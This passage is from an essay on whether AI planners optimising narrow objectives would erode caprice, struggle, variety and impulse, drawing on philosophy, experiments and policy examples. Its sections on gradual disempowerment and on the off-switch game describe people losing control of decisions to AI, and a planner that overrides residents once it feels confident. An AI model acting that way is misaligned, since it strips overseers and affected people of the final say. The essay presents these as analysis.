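Nearly everyone would have chosen to leave if people cared about reality above everything, or to stay if they simply clung to the life they knew. Each version had only about 24 readers, so a figure near 50 per cent could be wrong by about 20 percentage points, and the small difference between the last two rows is not meaningful. The prison result shows that most people would give up reality to avoid a miserable life, but they might still value reality.

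Dan Weijers examined the bias further in 2014. He gave people a version of Nozick's original question, and 84 per cent refused to enter the machine. Some gave reasons that the scenario was supposed to rule out, such as fear that the machine would break down. He then wrote a scenario about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without knowing it, so that neither was the status quo. People split 55 per cent to 45 on which life would be best for the stranger from then on. Weijers concluded that answers to such a scenario do not provide strong evidence against the view that only experience matters.

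These studies weaken Nozick's argument, because they suggest that much of the usual refusal to enter the machine comes from attachment to a familiar life. But some of that attachment may be reasonable. A woman who learns that she has spent 30 years in a machine may stay because she loves the simulated children she has known there. Calling this bias assumes that she should care only about reality or only about pleasure. In any case, people answer the same question differently, which gives a planner a reason to let them choose. Someone who leaves a pleasant machine for an uncertain life outside is claiming John's right to risk being unhappy.

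### Challenge when machines can do everything

Mond says that the State once cut the working day in Ireland to four hours, and the only results were unrest and a large increase in soma consumption. Since then, it has suppressed labour-saving inventions. Huxley's fictional example raises a problem for any planner that succeeds. If machines can do everything better than people, struggle becomes unnecessary, and the planner would have to create it or let it disappear.

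Eliezer Yudkowsky's post on boredom belongs to a series on what he calls Fun Theory, the study of what would make a future worth living in. LessWrong's overview, *Fun Theory*, begins with George Orwell's complaint that writers have never described a heaven or utopia where an ordinary person would actively want to be. Perfect peace and rest sound dull because they satisfy only one or two of the things people want. A good life also needs learning, love, company, beauty and challenge, so a future designed around pleasure alone would be a bad one. In the overview's account, people could drop values they would rather not have, such as bloodlust, but the aim is otherwise to serve the values they have now.

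Yudkowsky thinks challenge has to come with some control over the result. In *Free to Optimize*, he argues that a powerful AI which kept arranging events for people's benefit would take control of their lives away from them, even if each event was an improvement. He suggests it might instead improve the rules everyone lives under and leave people to make their own way. A woman who opens a restaurant under such rules can fail. If an AI secretly sent her enough customers every night to prevent that, she would be rich and happy, but she wouldn't have built a successful restaurant.

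In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do everything physically possible and people govern themselves well. Nobody would need to work, and many of the things people now do in their spare time would also become pointless. Bostrom considers shopping, exercise, learning and raising children. A man who runs to stay fit could take a pill instead, and a woman who studies Spanish to speak to her neighbours could have the language put into her brain. Parents might even find that a robot cared for their children better than they did.

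Bostrom thinks much would be left. People could feel intense pleasure and have experiences with some depth, such as understanding a proof or hearing great music. They could do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves purposes by choosing goals that can only be reached in a certain way. A helicopter can take someone to the top of a mountain, but if her goal is to climb it unaided, no machine can achieve it for her. Bernard Suits, whose book *The Grasshopper* (1978) influenced this discussion, defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He thought that people in utopia would have nothing to do except play games.

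The climber's goal may seem weak, since she could abandon it halfway up without consequence. Bostrom finds a stronger source of purpose in what people want from each other. A grandfather might want his granddaughter to play the violin at his birthday, and a perfect performance by a robot would not satisfy him. This gives her a real reason to practise for as long as she cares about him. Similarly, a couple who promised to raise their daughter themselves have a reason not to leave it to a robot. These purposes depend on the attitudes Strawson described, which a planner would undermine if it taught people to see each other as things to be managed.

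Conflict between people would provide more struggle than they might want. *The AI singularity … then what?*, published in *Faster, Please!*, a newsletter that favours technological progress, illustrates this with a scene from the film *Adaptation*. A writer asks a screenwriting teacher how to tell a story in which nothing much happens, as in the real world, and the teacher shouts at him that people find love, lose it and betray their friends every day. Wealth would prevent some of these dramas, but it could not settle a rivalry between two women who love the same man. An AI could end that rivalry only by changing what one of them feels. Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, similarly expects that people, if they survive and remain human, will not change much, however strange the world becomes.

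Games and records are less secure than Bostrom's account suggests, because people have to agree on what counts as doing something oneself. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to improve a tool-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, an attempt to finish the game as fast as possible with the help of software. The friend had never speedrun the game, but after a couple of days of prompting he had a new world record. A mountaineering club could refuse to recognise ascents by helicopter, but this contest already allowed software, so it is harder to say what the friend did wrong. The people who had spent years looking for faster routes may still feel that the contest is over.

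Banning machines from a game does not stop them from changing it, either. Burke (2026) writes in *What if Everything Goes Right?* that professional chess, like poker, has become in many ways the art of imitating a machine. Players still have to find the moves at the board under pressure, so the struggle has survived, but its aim has changed.

Bostrom cites children and retired people as evidence that people can live well without working. Children play and invent things, and pensioners with money and good health travel, play golf and see their grandchildren. *Nick Bostrom's AI Utopia Sounds Like Hell to Me* objects that both groups depend on other people's work. Parents work so that their children can play, and expect the children to contribute later. The writer recalls joining a fraternity in which 30 new members cleared tables and mopped floors every night and got angry at anyone who shirked.

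The comparison fails if machines do the mopping, because then nobody has to do the shirker's share. The rest of the objection is harder to answer. People may want others to need them, and a healthy pensioner who plays golf every day has usually spent decades being needed. Bostrom's examples do not show how someone would feel who had gone straight from childhood to retirement.

### Piper and Hanania

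The journalist Kelsey Piper raised this worry in a 2026 essay, *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?* Even if AI development goes well and makes the world a hundred or a thousand times richer, she doubts that most people would have much to look forward to. She argues that such powerful technology ought to produce a world people are "actively eager to live in", but that they would merely put up with the futures being proposed. She does not conclude that such wealth is bad. The commentator Richard Hanania, who otherwise admires her journalism, found the essay annoying and wrote a response.

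Pessimists and optimists disagree partly about how much weight to give to wealth. Surveys suggest that each doubling of income adds roughly the same amount to people's satisfaction with their lives. If this held far beyond the incomes economists have studied, a thousandfold rise (about ten doublings) would add only about 1.5 times as much satisfaction as a hundredfold rise (between six and seven). Ten doublings would still be a huge gain for someone who is poor now, and someone who is sick may look forward to being cured more than to having a career.

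On the other side, when people lose their jobs, their satisfaction falls by more than the lost income can explain. That supports Piper, but part of the fall may come from feeling ashamed or left out among people who have jobs. In 2003 the economist Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment seemed to hurt men less when more of the people around them were also out of work. If nobody worked, some of the unhappiness might disappear. The loss of purpose might remain, but nobody can measure that yet because no such society exists.

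Many Americans seem to share Piper's doubts. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that just over 2,000 Americans surveyed by the polling firm Blue Rose Research did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Their answers deserve weight because they would have to live in such a utopia. But like Nozick's readers, they are judging an unfamiliar life based on the one they know.

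In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to check for this. People who object to a change in one direction, and also to a change in the opposite direction, need to explain why things happen to be best as they are. Few people who dislike the idea of machines doing all the work would want to go back to washing clothes by hand or breaking stones for roads. They could answer that the present amount of work is about right because people are used to it, or that having less to do differs from having nothing to do that anyone needs. Piper's worry depends on the second answer, which would be a reason to object to the last stages of automation without regretting earlier ones such as the washing machine.

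## What present AI systems do to human variety and impulse

Kelsey Piper worries about a society in which machines have taken over nearly all the work. No such society exists, but people already live with AI systems that write for them, choose what they read and help officials make decisions. Experience with these systems gives some evidence on premise 1, that AI systems come to make society's decisions, and premise 2, that their objectives omit or penalise the traits in question.

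### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania began the most literal attempt to hand a public decision to AI, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a system called Diella a place in his cabinet. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, or competitions for government contracts, and rid them entirely of corruption. The government did not explain how people would supervise it. Diella began earlier that year as a virtual assistant on the state's website, helping people obtain official documents. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that Albania's National Agency for Information Society created it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

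Rama gave his reasons in an interview quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). He said that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, while Albania is a country of cousins. He hoped to remove loyalty to family and friends from tenders. People value that trait at home, but in a road contract it means taxpayers overpay an official's relative, and few critics of optimisation would want a planner to allow it there.

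In Diella's first year, the actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice it uses, sued the government for €1 million. She had agreed to appear as the website's assistant but says she did not agree to appear as a minister. Ta Nea reported in March 2026 that a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to continue. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls the project a smokescreen for embezzlement. By Diella's first anniversary, the agency that built it was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

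An incorruptible minister might not prevent such schemes. Suppose a ministry needs 200 desks and specifies a width of exactly 143 centimetres, a size only one company makes. An honest program would give that company the contract, because the official who wrote the specification had already decided the result. Rama has since described Diella more modestly. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports, and a good website could do much of that.

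A seat in the cabinet is therefore weak evidence for premise 1. Pittsburgh's adaptive traffic signals are better evidence because they do make decisions, though only about how many seconds a light stays green. In bail hearings and Queensland's camera system, where the stakes for each person are higher, software makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision, but that person may have less control than it appears. If a clerk has 400 recommendations to get through in a day, and approving one takes a click while rejecting one takes a written explanation, the software will in effect make most of the decisions.

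### How competition could push people out

People could lose control of decisions even if nobody intended it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run them. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If machines did the work and the fighting, and most tax came from companies with no employees, the government could ignore many complaints. Citizens could still vote, but companies could use their wealth to influence what the parties offered.

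This argument depends only on machines becoming a more competitive choice than people in almost every role, including making decisions, making art and keeping people company, and not on any AI system seeking power. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that the process is gradual only by comparison with the usual stories of a sudden takeover, so it need not be slow.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes the commercial part of this process in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay of his own views that OpenAI published in November 2026. He imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than human rivals could, even those using AI. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening. If this happens everywhere, people lose control of commerce, and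 the market may come to serve machines' demands at least as much as people's. Ball thinks many people in the AI industry privately consider this future inevitable, though not all of them think it good.

An example with two parcel companies shows how the incentive works. Each charges £10 a parcel, spends £9 delivering it and has half the market. Their dispatchers sometimes hold a van for a customer who is running late. One company replaces its dispatchers with software, which cuts its costs to £8.40 a parcel. It then lowers its price to £9.20 to win customers. If the other company matches that price and keeps its dispatchers, it earns 20p a parcel, but if it also switches to software, it earns 80p. Once both have switched, each has half the market again and earns 80p a parcel instead of £1. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* compares such outcomes to an arms race, which can trap countries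 that would all prefer to stop.

The comparison is not exact, because the companies' customers save 80p on every parcel and may think that a fair exchange for the loss of small favours. The harm is easier to see when many businesses do the same and people cannot find anyone with the authority to bend a rule. Hesitation, second thoughts and kindness to latecomers all take time, so competition discourages them even though no central planner has left them out of an objective.

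Ball objects that followers of the silent consensus have been wrong about speed. He told an audience at Harvard that someone who held this view five or ten years ago, and who heard what AI can do today, would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason for the delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute). Inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting organisations to adopt them happen at different speeds, so they expect AI to take decades to transform economies and societies. They also expect institutions to influence the direction of change.

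Slow adoption is consistent with the mechanism, since the parcel companies might still replace their dispatchers over 20 years. But it gives governments time to change the incentives, for instance by requiring every parcel company to employ somebody who can overrule the software. Neither company would then lose business to the other by keeping its dispatchers.

OpenAI asks for something similar for its own industry. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people, and says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September even though this hurt its competitive position. The pause shows that a company can resist competitive pressure for a while, but the request for shared rules suggests that OpenAI doubts it could do so alone for long. Outsiders have reason to be wary of such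 rules. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that Ball's proposals would leave a few companies in charge of the technology, and that he defends human control without explaining what makes human choices valuable.

Some people may also want to hand over decisions. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that many people at the AI company Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said that AI must answer to legitimate democratic processes. For now, premise 1 is mainly a forecast, supported by the strength of the incentives rather than by decisions that AI systems already make.

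### Stories written with AI help

Premise 2 is easier to test, because researchers can measure whether people who use AI produce less varied work. In an early experiment, published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories. One group worked without AI, a second could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

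The raters thought AI ideas improved the stories. Stories by writers who could ask AI for five ideas scored about 8 per cent higher for novelty than those written without AI, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories also became more alike. By Doshi and Hauser's measure, stories by writers who could ask for one AI idea were 10.7 per cent more similar to each other than those written without AI.

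Writers therefore face much the same problem as the parcel companies. Each writer does better by taking an idea from the model, but readers get a less varied collection. The effect is modest, though, and it comes from one short task in which everybody drew ideas from the same model.

### A river and a thief

If people used many different models, the models' habits might offset each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked chatbots. The researchers collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 language models. They used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and scored how closely the lists matched. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

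For 79 per cent of requests, a model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote identical sentences. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and Jiang and colleagues described a smaller group that compared it to a weaver.

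Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers about time will always resemble each other more than either resembles a blurb for an invented religion. A fairer comparison is between two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically scored about 0.7, and that 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models did repeat themselves, but a score of 0.8 does not prove that two answers share an idea.

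The new analysis also found no second group of answers comparing time to a weaver. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, about 80 per cent compared time to a river, and the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example makes the models look more repetitive than they usually are.

Schaeffer and colleagues removed some of the sameness by rewording the request. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. One measure of the answers' spread more than tripled. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise reliably, many more answers were too odd to classify, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any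 good. The narrowing is partly reversible, at least when users ask for something unusual or companies reword requests for them.

Training methods could explain part of the narrowing. Suppose raters give river metaphors an average of 8 out of 10 and glacier metaphors 7.9. A model trained only to earn the highest rating for each answer would write about rivers every time, although readers would hardly mind which they got. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, which softens the effect, but the objective still scores each answer separately and doesn't reward variety between them. Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness after collecting 25 human opinions on each of many answers. The programs that developers use to judge quality matched those opinions less well when people's tastes differed.

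### Similar texts and similar people

None of these measurements shows that people are becoming more alike. Two neighbours can get almost the same birthday toast from a chatbot and still feel differently about the sisters they are toasting. It is also unclear how varied their toasts would have been without help. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but abandoned the answers because they suspected that most participants had used AI.

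What people do after they stop using AI is better evidence of how it affects them. In an experiment reported in 2024, Qinghan Liu and colleagues followed 61 college students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. Their work improved while they had it, but returned to its earlier level when they worked without it on the seventh day and a month later. Their ideas were still more alike than those of students who had never used it. This suggests that people can pick up patterns from a model's output, although 61 students are too few to be sure.

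Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found no narrowing in a larger experiment. More than 800 people in over 40 countries thought of unusual uses for everyday objects after reading examples from earlier participants, from ChatGPT or from both. Their answers then became examples for later participants, so any effect could build up as it might in a real culture. Seeing many AI examples did not make people's individual ideas more creative, but the ideas became more varied as a group. Seeing only a few made no clear difference. The result may differ from Doshi and Hauser's because the AI examples gave people something to add to a shared pool of human ideas, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers could build a whole story on one suggestion from the model.

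Even if each writer stays the same, more similar texts could affect readers, who learn from unusual examples as the neighbours of Mill's eccentrics do. A teenager who reads mostly AI-assisted stories will find fewer odd ones, and may never find the one that would have made her want to write.

### Feeds that reward impulse

Recommender systems, which choose posts and videos for people, have by contrast often encouraged impulsive behaviour. Many of them maximise engagement, meaning clicks, likes and time spent, and people who act on impulse produce plenty of it. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the bail study, modelled such platforms with Manish Raghavan in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user has an impulsive self, which wants the next post now, and a reflective self, which cares whether the time was well spent, but the platform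 observes only what the user does.

A simplified version shows what can go wrong. A woman considers opening an app in the evening to see a post from a friend, which is worth 10 to her reflective self. Each further post is worth 1 but loses her sleep worth 2, so it leaves her 1 worse off. After each post, her impulsive self takes over with probability p and she views another; otherwise she stops. On average, she views p/(1 − p) further posts and her evening is worth 10 − p/(1 − p).

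| Chance of watching another post | Average posts per session | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 95% | 20 | −9 |

As the platform becomes harder to put down, her sessions grow longer and she gets less from them. When the chance passes 10 in 11, an evening on the app leaves her worse off than skipping it. Her reflective self can foresee this, so she deletes the app, and her engagement drops from about 11 posts an evening to none. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's full model, users can also spend long sessions on the platform that they hardly value, and making it more engaging can suddenly drive them away.

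More engagement can also be good for her. Suppose the platform improves its later posts until each is worth 3, so that watching one leaves her 1 better off. If she watches ten posts, her evening is worth 19. In the table, she also watched ten posts when the chance was 90 per cent, but that evening was worth 1. A platform that counts posts records the same result for both evenings.

The calculation assumes that people judge best when they reflect. A woman who stays up late laughing at silly videos may later think the fun was worth the lost sleep, and a planner that always followed her soberest judgement would make the mistake that Dostoevsky's narrator complained about. The case for following that judgement is stronger when she keeps deleting the app and reinstalling it.

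### An audit of Twitter

In a paper published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues examined how Twitter's engagement-based algorithm changed people's feeds. In February 2023 they collected tweets that the algorithm had selected for 806 users, along with tweets the same users would have seen if Twitter had shown them the latest from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about both sets.

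Anger appeared in 62 per cent of the political tweets that the algorithm selected, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 per cent, compared with 38 per cent. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political tweets. The study covers one platform at one time, and Twitter, now called X, has changed a lot since. It also measured what users saw, which may not have changed how they behaved.

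The two bodies of evidence point in opposite directions because the systems were optimised for different objectives. Ratings of single answers don't reward a model for variety, so variety tends to shrink. Anger raised the score that Twitter's algorithm was optimising, so the algorithm showed people more of it. Premise 2 is therefore true of some traits under some objectives. The suppression argument leaves out traits that raise the score, which a system may encourage and use, as a casino uses its customers' hope of winning.

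The woman with the app acts against her interest and her own wishes, on a platform designed to make her do so, which is different from the caprice that the Underground Man defended. She still has her impulses, and they make her easier to predict and steer.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. The new feeds contained less anger and hostility, but tended to show people more tweets that agreed with their own political side. Twitter could have served its users' considered preferences better by ranking tweets this way, but users would have had less contact with people who thought differently.

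## Designing AI that leaves room for these traits

A new objective, like the one Milli and colleagues tried on tweets, often fails to protect something the old one protected by chance. Designers can also keep a narrow objective and restrict what the system may do to raise its score.

### A floor under play

One rule would make room for play in the town with 100 hours a week, where the planner scored only output and safety and so left no time for it. If the residents require at least 20 hours for play, the planner will assign 40 hours to output, 40 to safety and 20 to play. This timetable has a true value of 17.12, only about 1 per cent below the best possible value of 17.32, even though the planner still does not score play.

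The residents don't have to set the floor very accurately. A floor of one hour raises the true value from 14.14 to 15.07, and a floor of five hours achieves more than half of the possible gain by raising it to 16.02. Any floor up to 88 hours is better than none.

However, the planner will never schedule more than the minimum amount of play, and it will meet that minimum in whatever way reduces productivity least. If people are least productive at four in the morning, it will schedule play then. The residents could ban that too, but only if they anticipated it.

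They could instead forbid the planner to schedule 20 of their hours. This is closer to what Robert Nozick called a side constraint, a limit on how anyone may pursue a goal. A planner whose goal was to protect as many free evenings as possible might cancel Ana's to save Ben's and Cleo's. Under a side constraint, it would not be allowed to cancel Ana's, whatever the benefit. Ana can spend the evening on football, a quarrel or nothing, so the rule protects caprice, boredom and play, as well as habits nobody has thought to list.

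Somebody still has to decide how many hours to protect and what people may do in them. If Ben plays the drums in his free hours, he could keep Cleo awake during hers. A majority vote would probably favour popular pastimes over those of eccentrics, who have few votes. The limit also works only if the planner cannot influence the people who set it. A planner that controlled the local news could persuade residents that 20 free hours were too many.

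### Asking before acting

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from people's behaviour. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), he and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel showed why such a machine might let people overrule it.

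Suppose the planner is considering cancelling the town's lantern parade. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that this would leave the residents 10 units better off and a 40 per cent chance that it would leave them 10 units worse off. Cancelling is therefore worth 2 units on average, and keeping the parade is worth 0. If the planner asks the residents, and they can tell whether cancelling would benefit them, they will agree only when it would. Asking is then worth 6 units on average, so the planner's uncertainty gives it a reason to ask.

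The planner has less reason to ask if people make mistakes. If the residents give the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, asking is worth 5, which is still more than the 2 from cancelling without asking. But if the planner learns more and becomes 95 per cent sure that the residents would be better off without the parade, cancelling is worth 9 and asking is worth 8.5, so it cancels without asking. In this example, the planner defers to the residents only while they are less likely to be wrong than it is.

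The arrangement therefore protects people who change their minds or have not yet said what they want, at least until the planner has learned a lot about them. It does little to protect capricious choices. If the residents voted to keep a dull parade purely to annoy the planner, the planner would probably treat the vote as an error, since it has no reliable way to tell which choices are errors.

The town could require the planner to obey a refusal, however confident the planner was. In the second case, this rule would leave the residents half a unit worse off per decision on average, which may be reasonable in exchange for keeping the final say. But the protection would then come from a rule, as it did with the free hours, rather than from the planner's uncertainty.

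### Norms for each job

Russell's machine still aims to satisfy people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the wrong target because people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and these preferences change over time and between situations. Some values may also be impossible to compare on a common scale. Learning a single score from behaviour is therefore suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

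Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. Designers would align many systems with different standards instead of aligning one powerful system with the preferences of all humanity. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than to satisfy its user's preferences as fully as possible.

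Hospital staff might agree that the scheduling system must leave 11 hours between shifts, share out Christmas duty fairly, and approve any swap that leaves the ward with enough nurses. A nurse who missed an evening with her daughter could then swap a shift to make up for it, without anyone having to put a number on what she owed the child. A waiter who follows the norms of his job brings a diner the fish she ordered, even if she chose steak over fish yesterday. Such norms leave room for value conflict and inconsistent preferences because they don't require a complete ranking of what people want.

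Norms based on social roles may leave less room for eccentricity. For much of the twentieth century, many British bank managers would not lend to a married woman without her husband's signature, and considered this part of doing the job well. Negotiation with everybody concerned might have changed the rule, but only if women had taken part and had some power to refuse. Some roles also exist to optimise something. If a parcel company writes the norms for its own dispatching software, it will probably include little about holding the van for latecomers.

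Negotiation is also slow, as some of the same researchers accept in a later paper, *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine and colleagues, 2025). They suggest that an AI system approximate the agreements people would reach, using quick rules of thumb when careful reasoning would take too much effort. This would make the idea more practical, but it would replace some real negotiation with a prediction of its result, and a rule of thumb is likely to miss an eccentric's objection.

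### Three kinds of pluralism

People may never agree on some norms. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) considers how a language model should behave in such cases and distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. A model has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers, steerable pluralism if a user can get it to answer from a particular point of view, and distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as some population does.

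Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo ask a model what to build on their vacant site. Ana wants a playground, Ben wants a library and Cleo wants a clinic. With Overton pluralism, the model would give the case for all three. With steerable pluralism, Ana could ask it to argue as someone who puts children first. With distributional pluralism, a model that matched the three residents would recommend each option a third of the time.

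Each kind protects disagreement but can go wrong. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and may exclude the view of the man who lives by candlelight. Steering can reduce a person to a stereotype. If Ana tells a model that she is a mother, it may never offer her the case for the clinic, even though she worries about her own mother's health. A model that matched a population would also reproduce its faults, including the tolerance of bribery that Kazeev and Phan don't want machines to copy.

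Early tests suggest that current models are not very pluralistic. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured Overton pluralism, the share of different viewpoints that an answer covers, using 1,209 Americans, 60 questions and eight models. They counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it felt that the answer represented them. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of a possible 1. A perfect score might not be desirable, since an answer that satisfied everyone could be very long and might include views with little evidence behind them.

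In another 2025 paper, *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant can make it worse at matching varied answers and adapting to an unfamiliar point of view. Training models on data from more than 40 sources, in which many answers were valid, often improved both abilities. This supports the view that the narrowing of AI-written stories and metaphors comes partly from choices that developers can change.

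Pluralism works best when people are looking for ideas or arguments. It helps less with building on the vacant site, where a planner could at most draw lots to give each resident a fair chance.

### Friction

A system could offer many points of view and still give people too little time to consider them. Brett Frischmann, who co-wrote *Re-Engineering Humanity*, argues in Scientific American's *Algorithm and Blues* that people need friction, meaning delay, effort or a decision point deliberately left in a process. His example is the queue at a grocery shop, which can be a nuisance but also gives people time to talk to a neighbour or put back something they don't need. He accepts that traffic jams may be pure waste, but objects that engineers treat browsing, getting lost and daydreaming the same way.

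Adding friction gives people time to reconsider, and there is some evidence that it works. In a 2023 study, David Grüning and colleagues followed 280 users of One Sec, an app that makes people wait briefly when they open a distracting app and then asks whether they still want to continue. They backed out 36 per cent of the time. By the sixth week, they were also trying to open the distracting apps 37 per cent less often than in the first week. These people had chosen to install One Sec, so the results may not apply to people whose employer or government imposes the delay.

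Friction can do serious harm when people have not chosen it and it makes something they need harder to get. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li (2019) studied what happened when the United States government closed some of the local offices that help people apply for disability benefits. The number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 per cent in the surrounding areas, and people with little education were among the worst affected. Applications fell by only 10 per cent, so the closures did not just discourage people who would have been refused anyway. Longer waits at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than longer journeys.

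Companies also use friction for their own benefit, for instance by letting customers subscribe with one click but requiring a phone call to cancel. A planner designed to favour delay in general would have no reason to reject this practice.

Even Frischmann's queue takes up a lot of time. If 200 shoppers a day each wait five minutes, they lose nearly 17 hours between them, and a father with a screaming toddler is unlikely to use his five minutes to reflect. The Dutch supermarket chain Jumbo found a way to keep some of the benefit with less waiting. In 2019 it introduced a "chat checkout", a slow till for customers who want to talk, while everybody else can use a faster one. This works well for conversation, but the shoppers who most need time to reconsider will probably choose the fast till.

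Friction seems easiest to defend when the person it slows down has asked for it, or when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. A short delay before someone transfers her life savings to a stranger meets the second condition, while a long form for a disabled applicant meets neither.

### People who notice different things

The proposals so far protect these traits mainly for the sake of the people who have them. Takahashi (2026) argues in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* that differences in how people think also benefit everyone else by helping to detect errors, because people who see the world differently notice problems that others miss.

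On his account, people can disagree before they reach any conclusions, because they may ask different questions about the same event, such as whether it is dangerous, fair, or profitable. Answering a question requires a compressed picture of the world that keeps whatever matters to that question. Attention and memory are limited, so nobody can keep a picture for every question. A Prussian forester walking through the woods estimated the timber, while a villager with goats would have noticed the undergrowth disappearing.

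Takahashi therefore wants AI systems to act as mediators that translate one person's picture into terms another person could use and record what the translation lost. He describes the aim as "processability, not agreement". In the forest, a mediator might have told the foresters that the villagers were reporting fewer plants and insects, without deciding which group was right about what the woods were for.

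Variety in how people think could greatly reduce the number of errors a group misses. Suppose ten inspectors each notice half of the faults in a bridge. If they think alike, they all miss the same half, but if what each one notices is independent of what the others notice, together they miss only about one fault in a thousand. Variety also produces false alarms. If each inspector has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a fault in a sound bridge, ten independent inspectors have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one false report. Somebody has to decide which reports to investigate, and a mediator that did this would have much of a planner's power.

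Takahashi's proposal is a research programme, so nobody yet knows how well such a mediator would work. It also has the same limit as Mill's first argument for eccentricity, because it values people's differences for what they help discover. A planner with ten differently designed AI inspectors might no longer need ten different people. A mother's grief when her daughter leaves home may reveal no error, but she might not want to be without it.

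### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Two AI companies have published rules that deal with some of these traits. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and favours good judgement over strict rules in most situations. It says that if someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. A climber who asked for help planning a risky ascent should therefore get it, perhaps with a warning.

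The constitution is more cautious about breaking the law. Under its guidance, Claude should "take care" when helping with minor crimes that harm only the person committing them, such as jaywalking. This doesn't forbid such help, and people can jaywalk without a chatbot. But a model that hesitated over these requests would discourage some of the harmless lawbreaking that Marlinspike thinks societies learn from.

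Anthropic also wants Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. It wants Claude to avoid lecturing people or doubting their ability to make informed decisions. Claude should use evidence and sound argument to change people's minds, not exploit their weaknesses. Because it talks to so many people, it should also be wary of making their views more alike.

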